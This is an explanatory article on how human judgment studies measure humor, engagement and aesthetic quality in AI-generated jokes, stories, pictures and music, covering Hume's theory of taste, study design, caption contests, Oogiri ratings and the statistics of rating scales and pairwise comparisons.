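# Human judgment studies of humor, engagement and aesthetic quality in AI-generated work

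## Judging work that has no right answer

In human judgment studies of AI-generated work, people assess jokes, stories, pictures or music made by a machine so that researchers can learn whether the work is funny, engaging or beautiful, and whether one system does better than another. Such studies are older than today's language models. In 1997 Kim Binsted and colleagues tested JAPE, a program that assembled punning riddles from dictionaries, on 120 children aged eight to eleven. As Gatt and Krahmer (2018) recount in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, the children saw JAPE's riddles mixed with riddles from joke books and with questions that were not jokes, such as what you get when you cross a horse with a donkey (a mule). For each one they answered whether it was a joke and how funny it was. They found JAPE's riddles funnier than the non-jokes and, in general,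 less funny than the human ones, although the riddle they rated highest was JAPE's. In 2013 Petrovic and Matthews had people rate jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y" without knowing where they came from. The raters found the program's jokes funny in 16 percent of cases and jokes by people on Twitter in 33 percent. Both programs filled in templates, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use this way of testing.

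Studies like these exist because the only way to find out whether a joke is funny is to try it on people. A sum, by contrast, can be checked by adding again, and its answer doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. Many tasks lie somewhere between the two. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a scale that runs from counting a name in a document to tasks for which people must draw on their own background and beliefs, such as spotting sexist language. In the middle are tasks that written guidelines can define well but on which sensible people will still sometimes differ. The boundaries are vague. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that people disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, which most would call factual matters.

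### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers check a label or a score. The claim that humor or beauty has no ground truth can mean at least three things, and the philosopher David Hume set out a version of each in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Suppose 100 people look at a cartoon with two captions, one by model A and one by model B, and 60 find B's funnier.

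There may still be a truth here about an audience. Hume thought the rules of composition were only general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. On this view, "B's caption is funnier" means that it amuses more people in some population, and the 60 votes for it estimate how many. The researcher then needs a sample that resembles the population, but its members need no special skill. The 40 who chose A are not mistaken, because the study is measuring how opinion splits. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of the judgments that AI developers collect for training, compares this use of people to a poll. Coyne adds that high agreement among them does not measure such a poll's quality, because a varied population ought to give varied answers.

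Someone else might hold that most of the 100 are poor judges and that the truth is whatever good judges converge on. Hume proposed this, defining the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of critics with strong sense, delicate feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. To show that such delicacy can be real, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine; one detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. A study on this model needs a few qualified people, perhaps cartoon editors, and some evidence of their skill that does not depend on the captions in question, which is hard to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the standard objection that the definition is circular if good critics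 are the ones who like the best art and the best art is what good critics like. Picking critics by Hume's five traits avoids the circle but starts a regress, since someone must judge whether their feeling is delicate enough. Hume replied that who has these traits is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. But captions have no equivalent of the key in the barrel, so a researcher who relies on experts has to defend the choice of experts.

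Or there may be no fact beyond each person's response. Hume stated this view forcefully ("All sentiment is right") before qualifying it. Philosophers of language now discuss it as faultless disagreement. In the example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty, Margaret says that they are not, and neither seems to be in error. Philosophers dispute what this shows about the meaning of "tasty", and they have cited such cases both for and against the view that there are real facts about taste. If there is no such fact, both the 60 and the 40 are right about themselves, and a study should find out what each person likes and whether the liking lasts by asking the same people about many captions and asking some of them twice. A magazine could still use the group average, but the average would not show that anyone was wrong.

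Hume objected that nobody consistently applies the principle that all tastes are equal. It seems plausible only when the works are close in merit, and Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton was like calling a molehill as high as Teneriffe. But he accepted that even good critics can differ through no fault of their own, as when a reader loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. This suggests that the three views need not compete in every case. Any sample of people may give nearly the same verdict when comparing a garbled caption with a good one, but two competent captions will divide them, and then it matters a great deal which of the three meanings the researcher had in mind.

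### The steps of a study

A researcher who wants to know whether model B's captions are funnier than model A's in general starts with the construct, the quality that the study sets out to measure, as distinct from the question used to measure it. "Funny" covers wit, silliness, surprise and whatever makes people laugh aloud. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend narrowing such a broad concept to an explicit definition before designing any questionnaire. They complain that machine learning researchers often skip this step and leave judges to supply their own definitions. Kraus and Kroll, by contrast, think that no set of rules can fully define a concept like this one, and that rigid rules get in the way of the ordinary understanding a study is trying to capture. The two positions are partly compatible,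 because the researcher can specify whose amusement counts and when (say, that of adult magazine readers on first reading) and still let those readers decide what "funny" means.

The researcher next chooses the items, which are the individual jokes, stories, pictures, replies or pieces of music that people will judge. Here, each item is a caption under its cartoon. The researcher draws 200 cartoons at random from the kind the claim is about and takes the first caption each model writes, because choosing the best of ten would mix the researcher's own taste into the result. It also helps to look through the items at this stage, because people can disagree about an item for different reasons. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous items, which lack information needed for a judgment, from clear items that are open to several valid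 views, and distinguishes both from plain error, such as a lapse of attention. A caption about a detail too small to see on a phone is ambiguous, and the researcher should repair or drop it. A caption that jokes about a funeral may be clear and still divide people, and dropping it would make the models' humor look less divisive than it is.

The choice of raters, who may be volunteers, paid workers or experts, depends on what the researcher means by "no ground truth." Kraus and Kroll, who wanted to know which of two content filters suited the users of a business product, recruited 86 people online who resembled those users in features such as education and country, and dropped six who failed an attention check. Researchers can calculate how many judgments they need, but few do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of human evaluation in computational linguistics papers on long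 texts, found a median sample of 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040. Fifteen percent of the papers gave no sample size, and 23 percent did not give the number of raters. None used a power analysis, which estimates beforehand how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If raters simply choose between captions from two models, a study with 170 independent choices has a good chance (80 percent, by the usual convention) of detecting a preference only if about 61 percent of people really favor one model. Detecting a true preference of 55 percent takes nearly 800 choices.

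Before anyone sees a caption, the researcher hides its source, which is called blinding. Hume described the same idea when he said a critic should consider only the work and forget any friendship or enmity with its author. In the caption study, the researcher leaves out model names, shuffles which caption appears on the left, and removes giveaways such as the quotation marks one model tends to add.

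Small changes in the wording of a question can change what a study measures. "Which caption do you find funnier?" asks for the rater's own response. "Which would most people find funnier?" asks for a prediction about an audience, and "Which is the better piece of comic writing?" invites the rater to judge as a critic would. Coyne makes the same point about offensive text, where asking whether an output is offensive differs from asking whether most people would think so. A small pilot shows whether raters understand the question as the researcher does.

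The way a study collects preference judgments affects its result. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine raters compared anonymous 35-word openings from twelve text generators and one collection of real text. They picked the more fluent, natural and coherent opening, or skipped the pair if undecided. After removing four flagged entries, the researchers had 300 judgments for 78 possible pairings of sources, fewer than four per pairing on average. They treat the outcome as a rough check on their automatic scores, which seems right. Skips did not count toward the rankings. If raters skip mostly the close calls, the remaining answers will make the sources look further apart than raters found them.

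Suppose 600 of the 1,000 caption judgments favor B, with B winning every pair three votes to two. A majority vote on each pair gives B all 200 pairs, while the share of votes gives B 60 percent. Both calculations are correct. Coyne argues that collapsing votes into a verdict can be appropriate when disagreement is noise around one right answer, and that a percentage fits better when the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion. For a question about an audience's amusement, then, 60 percent is the better figure to report. Saying that B won every time would be badly misleading, because 40 percent of the judgments went against it.

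Last, the researcher states how far the result might be off. The 1,000 answers are not independent, because each rater gave 20 of them, and a rater who loves puns will keep voting for the model that makes puns. If they were independent, the usual 95 percent interval would run from 57 to 63 percent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that ignoring this dependence can make a dataset seem more powerful than it is, and recommends having more people judge each item. If a tenth of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between raters, the standard correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 answers then count as about 345 independent ones, and the interval widens to 55–65 percent. B still comes out ahead, but it might not have if its true lead were half as large.

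### Reliability and validity

A study can follow all these steps and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) distinguishes reliability from validity with two borrowed questions, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when the same raters, or different ones, judge the same items again. Validity is how well it captures the construct it is meant to capture.

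Each ruler reading of a person's height equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors are as often too high as too low, the average of many readings approaches h. Averaging can't correct the heights people report on dating sites, because men and women both overstate their height, men by more. Funniness is harder still to measure because, like socioeconomic status, another example in *Measurement and Fairness*, it can't be observed directly. Researchers infer socioeconomic status from income, education and similar information. Repeating a measurement can at least reveal problems. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and teaching ability hardly changes that fast.

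Consistent ratings are only weak evidence that a study measured what it meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Presumably, people falling off trampolines met the written definition of violence.

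The caption study could go wrong in the same way. Suppose B writes longer captions and hurried raters mistake length for effort. The raters would agree with one another and give the same answers next month, but the study would have measured length. Adding raters would make the result more precise without correcting the error. Wallach and colleagues note that an abstract concept has no agreed set of correct scores to check against, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. The researcher can check whether B still leads among captions of equal length, whether the preferred captions also make people laugh when they are recorded reading them, and whether readers share those captions with friends. None of these checks is conclusive alone. *Measurement and Fairness* treats validity as a matter of degree, which a researcher supports by argument.

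### From measurement to training

Mistakes of this kind matter beyond research papers because AI developers train models on similar judgments, collected in bulk as preference data, or records of which of two or more outputs people preferred. Coyne describes one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Raters rank outputs, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, and they then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to score any output. The developers then adjust the original model to produce outputs with higher scores. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train on the preferences directly. Either way, the model learns to produce what raters rewarded, so if they mistook length for wit, the next model will write longer captions.

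## Turning humor, engagement and beauty into questions for raters

Researchers who want to measure humor, engagement or beauty have to turn each into a question that a rater can answer in a few seconds, and every wording leaves something out. A rater can answer "How funny is this caption?" without considering whether the joke is new, whether other people would laugh or whether it is worth repeating. These omissions matter in *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, where readers and editors judge the same captions in different ways.

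### The New Yorker caption contest

Since 2005, *The New Yorker* has printed cartoons without captions and invited readers to supply them. *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks*, a blog post, reproduces an interview in which the deputy cartoon editor, Rachel Aster Perlman, explains the procedure. About 4,000 captions arrive each week. Readers rate them online as "funny," "somewhat funny" or "unfunny," and an algorithm sorts the results. Perlman and the cartoon editor, Emma Allen, then choose three finalists, consulting the hundred or so captions that readers ranked highest. Readers' votes alone decide the winner.

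Readers rate each caption on its own, editors pick three from about a hundred, and voters compare those three. The editors also weigh originality. When many entrants gave a poker-playing hammerhead shark the line "card shark," Perlman objected that it was a pun and that it wasn't unique. A reader who saw the line only once might have found it funny. The caption that readers rate highest can therefore be eliminated before the vote, and the winner may be neither the readers' favorite nor the editors'. Anyone who reports that a model can recognize "the winning caption" needs to specify whether readers, editors or voters chose it.

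Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, compiled 14 years of cartoon caption contests, about 250 of which had crowd ratings, more than 114 million in total. Three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, looked at pairs of captions for the same cartoon and chose the better one. They matched the crowd's choice 83.7 percent of the time and the editors' choice 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of that gap may exist because the two figures rest on different pairs of captions, and a caption the editors passed over may have been nearly as good as a finalist. Hessel and colleagues add that raters greatly outnumber editors, so the crowd's ranking may be statistically more stable. A version of GPT-3 trained on the contest matched the editors more often than the three people did, at 69.8 percent, presumably because it had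 learned patterns in the editors' choices that an outsider would have no reason to know.

A study that recruits experts still has to decide whose taste to measure, and the experts need to know whether to give their own verdict or predict the crowd's. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th, and experts picked the higher-ranked one about 90 percent of the time. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between captions by rewarding it for picking the one the crowd preferred. The model could earn more for reasoning in a style based on captionists' guidelines, but only if it had chosen correctly.

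*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, uses the crowd's ratings as the answer key. The model must pick out a top-ten caption from among others ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict this crowd's ratings, though in a contest with 6,000 entries the wrong answers also rank in about the top sixth. Hessel and colleagues warn against treating even the editors' selections as ground truth for funniness, and they describe the contest as covering a narrow range of humor from one culture and style.

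Other caption studies add further conditions to what counts as funny. The 12 raters in *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) scored captions from 1 to 5 and were told to give a 1 to any caption that was irrelevant to the cartoon before considering how funny it was, so an irrelevant caption would have scored 1 even if it made a rater laugh. *AI Humor Generation* (2025) set its condition through recruitment. The researchers advertised for members of Gen Z who liked Instagram caption humor, and didn't mention that AI had written some of the captions. A high score in that study means that a caption amused people who already liked this kind of humor.

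The magazine's own raters can also judge captions without knowing that AI wrote them. The online publication The Pudding (2022) entered GPT-3 captions in ten of the contests, and one caption reached the top 200.

### Oogiri and the parts of a joke

A single funniness score doesn't show why a joke worked. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what makes answers funny in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a topic. One topic is a taxi driver who has "awakened," as if to magical powers, and in one answer, the driver offers to make the traffic jam disappear.

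The researchers took 200 topics, half of them text and half pictures, and prepared eight answers to each. Three came from people on Oogiri websites, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. The fourth was a top-voted answer to a different topic. GPT-4.1 wrote a deliberately serious answer, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a humorous one. Four native Japanese speakers scored each answer from 0 to 4 on six qualities, and no rater saw more than one kind of answer to the same topic. The qualities were novelty (others would not think of the answer), clarity (its meaning was obvious at once), relevance (it was connected to the topic), intelligence (how sophisticated it was), empathy (how relatable the situation and feelings were) and overall funniness, which was meant to take everything into account.

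| Answer | Novelty | Clarity | Relevance | Intelligence | Empathy | Overall funniness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.63 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 2.04 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 2.32 | 2.57 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Human, fewest votes | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.28 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.62 |
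| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 1.37 | 2.84 | 3.06 | 1.79 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Answer to another topic | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Ratings of novelty, relevance or clarity can't substitute for a rating of funniness. Answers to the wrong topic beat the average human answer on novelty but came last on funniness, while the serious answers had the highest relevance and weren't funny either. The misplaced answers had won the most votes under their own topics, so they were presumably clear enough there, yet raters gave them 0.90 for clarity. Raters must have been judging whether the answer made sense as a reply, which overlaps with relevance.

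Of the five component scores, empathy correlated most strongly with funniness, and it was also where the models fell furthest behind the best human answers. Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models lack empathy. The scores are poor evidence for this, because raters were judging whether they could relate to a line of text, a quality called "relatability" in the English version of the instructions for model raters. The correlation may be partly a product of the questionnaire, because the same person gave all six scores and was told to draw on the other qualities when rating overall funniness.

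The models' answers were funnier than the least popular human answers but less funny than the average ones. The most popular human answers are a demanding comparison because each had ranked above at least nine others on its website, while each model wrote one answer per topic.

Sakabe and colleagues also had the three models score the answers with the same six questions. The models' funniness scores correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.17 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that they ranked the answers identically. Averaging the scores of only four people leaves noise that lowers any such correlation, but noise can't explain the gap on the misplaced answers. People gave the misplaced answers 0.68 for funniness on average, while GPT-4.1 gave them 2.41 and Gemini 3.29. The models' funniness scores correlated most closely with their novelty scores. All three models date from mid-2025, so the figures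 describe an earlier generation.

### Joke writers as forecasters

Studies can also ask raters to predict what other people would find funny. For *JEST*, a 2026 benchmark for programs that score jokes, Toplyn and Amir asked seven professional joke writers how "typical American adults" would react to 80 short texts. The scale was 0 (no reaction), 1 (a smile), 2 (a chuckle) and 3 (a laugh). Toplyn and Amir thought live audiences would be the best judges but impractical for 80 texts, so they used the writers, who had more than 120 years of television experience between them and had listened to hundreds of studio audiences.

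Each text consists of an ordinary remark and a reply. In one, a clothing brand sells pajamas that look like office wear, so that people can get fired and go straight back to bed. ChatGPT wrote the opening remarks. Witscript, a joke-writing program, wrote the punch lines, and ChatGPT wrote plain continuations for the texts meant to be unfunny. Toplyn and Amir, who both have a background in comedy, then picked 80 texts whose ratings they expected to spread evenly over the four scores.

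Some writers scored much more generously than others, with averages ranging from 0.35 to 1.74. For the final scores, Toplyn and Amir used the median from only three of the seven writers, those whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.40 to 0.68. But they chose these three after seeing the ratings, and the three already used the scale in much the same way, so joke writers in general shouldn't be expected to agree as closely. The share of texts that a majority put in the "very funny" category also rose, from 18 to 35 percent.

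The order of the texts hardly changed, since the averages of the seven and of the three correlated at 0.95. JEST's ranking of texts by funniness is therefore fairly stable. Whether a text would get a laugh or only a chuckle is much less certain, because that depends on which writers are kept, and no sample of typical adults rated the texts. Toplyn and Amir partly defend the more generous raters by arguing that a chatbot should respond warmly to its user's jokes, which is a sensible aim for a product but unrelated to how audiences react.

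GPT-5.1's scores correlated with JEST's at 0.78, far above the Oogiri figures. Some of the high correlation may come from telling jokes apart from plain continuations, though GPT-5.1 is also newer than the models in the Oogiri study. Even those older models agreed well with people about answers that weren't meant to be funny.

### Engagement as report and as behavior

Engagement is harder to define than funniness because the word covers both a state of mind and a pattern of behavior. Self-reports ask raters how interesting a story was or how absorbed they felt, and these can differ too. An article on tax law may interest someone who needs it without absorbing them. *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a 2026 study of machine-written stories by Sathya, Huang and Cheng, lists engagement as a feature of craftsmanship, alongside style and logical coherence. It describes a separate group of questions,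 on emotional impact, empathy and whether a story provokes thought, as capturing "affective and intellectual engagement." Two studies could therefore both report high engagement after asking raters about different experiences.

Behavioral measures record what people do, such as whether they read on, how long a session lasts and whether they come back. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts without asking anyone a question. They used choices people had already made, such as upvoting a joke, following an author's work or reading an article often enough to put it on a most-read list. About 219 million of the judgments are reactions to news organizations' posts on Twitter. The dataset groups all of these as community votes, although a click, a follow and an angry reply mean different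 things.

Self-reported engagement can be higher or lower than behavior suggests. A reader may call a novel gripping but stop at chapter three because their train has arrived. Someone else may spend an hour with a chatbot because its answers keep missing the point, in which case the long session reflects frustration. People also return out of habit to a news feed that they say bores them. Self-reports can be inaccurate too, because raters give them afterward, when memory has simplified the experience, and may want to please the researcher or seem discerning.

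Circumstances affect behavior as well. Spangher and colleagues tested whether features that predicted popularity belonged to the text or to something outside it, such as the time of posting. Popularity can also reinforce itself. One of the two websites behind the Oogiri study shows current vote counts during voting, which may favor early answers and those already ahead. The other website hides the counts. All these ambiguities carry over when developers use engagement as a training signal.

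Paying raters removes one of the most informative behaviors, which is stopping when they lose interest. Sathya and colleagues paid people £1.25 to read and rate a story of about 400 words, so the raters had a reason to finish whether or not they wanted to know how it ended. A study could instead offer several openings, let people stop when they like and ask them why they stopped, so that researchers could compare what each reader did with what they reported.

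### Liking, beauty and technical quality

Aesthetic quality looks easier to measure than it is because people will readily give a picture or a song one overall score. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, report that studies most often reduce aesthetic quality to how much a listener likes a piece or finds it interesting. They recommend separating affective responses (changes in emotion or mood), hedonic responses (liking or disliking) and aesthetic responses (which concern beauty, elegance or coherence within a style). For example, a listener may find a requiem beautiful, feel sad and not want to hear it again, or may enjoy a pop song without finding it elegant.

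Technical quality in sound means freedom from noise, unwanted distortion and similar faults. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a recording with a clean reference version, which works less well for music than for speech because musicians use distortion on purpose. Lerch and colleagues warn that inexperienced listeners who are simply asked about quality may confuse the merit of a piece with the sound of the recording. A program that writes good melodies could then lose to one that writes dull melodies but plays them on a better synthesizer. To compare compositions, researchers should play every piece on the same instruments. If they are comparing finished recordings, they should let the sound vary but ask about it in a separate question.

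Studies of pictures suffer from much the same confusion. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on generating pictures from text, most of them from 2017 to 2022. Only 20 used human raters. Of those, 18 asked about overall quality and 14 about how well the picture matched its description. Eighteen reported the number of pictures, but only four reported the number of ratings per picture, and none reported how far raters agreed. Without those last two figures, a reader can't tell whether one program's lead reflects shared taste or the opinions of a few people. The 2026 review *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found similar gaps in papers on long texts.

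Otani and colleagues then tested how much the wording matters, using 100 photographs and 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. One questionnaire asked about general quality and match with the description, using a five-point scale with standard labels. The other used more exact labels and asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real instead of asking about quality. Agreement on the match rose from an alpha of 0.07 with the first questionnaire to 0.26 with the second. Alpha was 0.18 for the quality question and 0.39 for the question that replaced it.

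The first of these gains is a clear improvement, because raters were still judging the match. The second came from asking about realism instead of quality, which suited Otani and colleagues because they wanted to measure realism. For a researcher who wants to know which pictures people find beautiful, the new wording would raise agreement but measure the wrong thing. Raters could agree that a sharp, ugly photograph of a parking lot is more realistic than a lovely watercolor.

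### Creativity and enjoyment in short stories

Separate questions are useful only if raters answer them differently. Sathya and colleagues tested this for creativity and enjoyment, using 12 stories by Gemini 3.0 Pro that combined three subjects with four tones: surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical. Each of 115 English-speaking raters read one story and immediately scored it for creativity and enjoyment. They then scored 11 features, including surprise, empathy and fidelity to the topic, before scoring creativity again.

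The first creativity score and the enjoyment score correlated at 0.757, so raters who found a story creative usually enjoyed it too. When the researchers split enjoyment and the second creativity score into high and low, 95 of the 115 raters were high on both or low on both. Of the other 20, 16 found their story creative but not enjoyable, and only 4 found it enjoyable but not creative.

Despite this, the paper calls creativity and enjoyment orthogonal, meaning that they vary independently. The argument rests on regression, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a score while holding the others constant. Across the 11 features, the weights for creativity and for enjoyment were almost uncorrelated. But the paper gives inconsistent weights. Fresh vocabulary, for instance, has a weight of 0.436 for creativity and 0.089 for enjoyment in one place, and 0.18 and −0.11 in another.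 The paper also combines the features into four groups, which yield these equations:

creativity = 0.31 × novelty + 0.42 × resonance + 0.18 × value − 0.09 × adherence

enjoyment = −0.03 × novelty + 0.51 × resonance + 0.28 × value + 0.15 × adherence

Resonance, which covers emotional impact, empathy and provoking thought, has the largest weight in both creativity and enjoyment. Novelty counts for much more in creativity than in enjoyment, and this is the one difference that holds despite the inconsistencies. This suggests that raters rewarded moving stories on both scales and gave surprising stories extra credit for creativity. Novelty may therefore be a poor guide to what readers enjoy, but the experiment does not come close to showing that judgments of creativity and enjoyment are independent.

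After going through the features, 41 raters raised their creativity score, 18 lowered it and 56 kept it the same. Those who raised it had enjoyed their stories less (3.25 on average, against 4.74 for those who didn't change). Reflection can't have caused this difference, because raters scored their enjoyment before they reflected, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reflection reduces enjoyment. People who disliked a story probably gave it a low creativity score at first and so had more room to raise it.

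Even a long list of features may miss part of what people respond to. To estimate how much, Spangher and colleagues used language models to propose written criteria, scored texts against them and predicted people's choices from the scores. They then trained a model that could also learn from the texts directly. Where this model predicted better, the criteria had missed something in the texts that mattered to people. By this estimate, criteria could express at least 85 percent of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humor, creative writing and peer review. They allowed for useful criteria that their search had failed to find, and they do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people share but struggle to put into words.

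## Rating scales, comparisons and the scores computed from them

Asking people to rate captions with numbers can produce a different ranking than asking them to choose between captions, even when the people, captions and question are the same. The answer format also limits what researchers can calculate from the responses.

### Forms of answer

In *On the Wings of Imagination*, raters gave each caption a 1 for "not funny," 2 for "slightly funny," 3 for "moderately funny," 4 for "funny" or 5 for "very funny." Researchers usually average such scores, and in that study the best caption-writing method averaged 3.54 on one set of cartoons, against 3.16 for the runner-up. That lead of 0.38 has a clear meaning only if every step on the scale is the same size, so that "not funny" is as far from "slightly funny" as "funny" is from "very funny." For many people the first step is probably bigger, because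 it separates a joke that worked from one that didn't. Some raters are also stricter than others, as was the case with the joke writers who scored the JEST texts. A rater who gives an early caption a 5 also can't give a better one a higher score.

Magnitude estimation removes that ceiling. The researcher gives a reference caption a value such as 100 and asks raters to score other captions in proportion, using any number, so a caption twice as funny gets 200. Because the answers are ratios, researchers usually average their logarithms, which makes 50 and 200 average out to 100. The scores depend on how funny each rater finds the reference. If Ann loves the reference and Ben finds it feeble, Ann may give a new caption 50 and Ben may give it 300, even though they enjoy the new caption equally. The reference value also acts as an anchor, pulling answers toward itself.

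In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two items and picks one. Strict and lenient raters then count equally, and nobody has to decide what a 4 means. But the wins and losses don't measure how good an item is, since a caption can win every time by being the less bad of two. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish selecting the best model from finding out how good it is. Comparisons help only with selection. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a website where people compared machine-written one-liners and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad." They collected 2,543 comparisons, but when they trained a model to predict preferences, they discarded those two answers, which were the only information about how good the one-liners were in absolute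 terms.

The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly with the number of systems. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n systems, which is 36 for nine systems and 666 for 37. Best-worst choice collects more comparisons per screen. The rater sees, say, four captions and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats the other three and B and C both beat D, so two clicks settle five of the six pairs. Researchers often score each item by how often it was best minus how often it was worst. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a ranking of joke-writing models, lists best-worst choice among the formats that humor researchers have tried. This format still doesn't show whether the best of the four captions was any good, and the rater has to keep all four in mind at once.

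Rating scales and comparisons can produce similar rankings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, report that the organizers of a yearly machine translation contest tried scores from 0 to 100 in 2016 and got nearly the same ranking of systems as from comparisons. But translation raters can look at a correct translation, which gives them a shared idea of what deserves 100, while joke raters have no equivalent reference.

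### What an average rating assumes

In the most common procedure, people rate outputs and researchers rank systems by their average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask when this ranking reflects what people prefer. They borrow the economic concept of utility, which is how much a person benefits from something, here a text. In these terms, a system that writes jokes is like a lottery whose prizes are jokes of varying utility, and its average rating estimates their average utility.

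John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which ranking lotteries by their average prize matches a person's preferences. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and their preferences must not form a circle. If they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they must find some mixture of X and Z exactly as good as Y. Mixing the same third lottery into both X and Y must not change which one they prefer.

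That last condition, called independence, often fails for products. Suppose model X is funnier than model Y and neither ever writes a slur. If both started writing slurs in the same small share of their outputs, a magazine might refuse to use either, so it would no longer prefer X even though X's average score would still be higher. Comparisons have a related weakness, since a model that wins 60 of 100 can still be the worse choice if one of its 40 losses was a slur.

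Rounding causes another problem, even for a rater who sees all the steps on the scale as equal. Suppose the rater's enjoyment runs from 0 to 5 and the rater always rounds up. System X writes two jokes worth 2.1 each, and both get a 3. System Y writes one worth 2.9 and one worth 1.9, which get a 3 and a 2. Y's jokes are better on average (2.4 against 2.1), but X has the higher average rating (3 against 2.5). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than one point apart, and note that new systems often improve on old ones by less than that. They don't show that reversals are common. When each system's jokes vary widely in quality, rounding adds about half a point to every system's average, so the difference between systems changes little.

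They also object to averaging across people. If one rater scores between 0 and 10 on a 100-point scale and another between 90 and 100, their numbers don't measure utility in the same units. This matters most when the two rate different systems. If both rate X and Y, the second rater's generosity raises both systems' scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. But a rater who uses the whole scale still has more influence on the result than one who stays near the middle. To make utilities comparable, all raters would have to agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores, which is plausible for translations but unrealistic for jokes.

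Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remedy, system-level probabilistic assessment, leaves the weighing of outputs to the rater. Each person reads several outputs from systems X and Y and estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that X is the better writer. The researcher then tests whether the average estimate differs from 50. They tried the method on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ninety raters each read stories for five prompts without being told which of the five "systems" was human. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, Ada, and to be indifferent between human stories and those of the largest, Davinci.

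| Comparison | Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | First's lead in average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

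By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's count, the probability question recovered all five expected results and the ratings recovered only two. But they used a 10 percent significance level, and two of the ten results depend on it. At the usual 5 percent level, the probability question recovers four, because it loses its result for Ada and human writers. The ratings recover three, because they no longer show a preference for Davinci over human writers, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected no such preference.

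They also say that lack of data can't explain why the ratings failed, because every test had almost full power to detect the observed difference. That can't be right for the two tests between model sizes that are marked as not significant, since a test with that much power would have found the difference significant. Both differences are in the expected direction, so more data might have made them significant.

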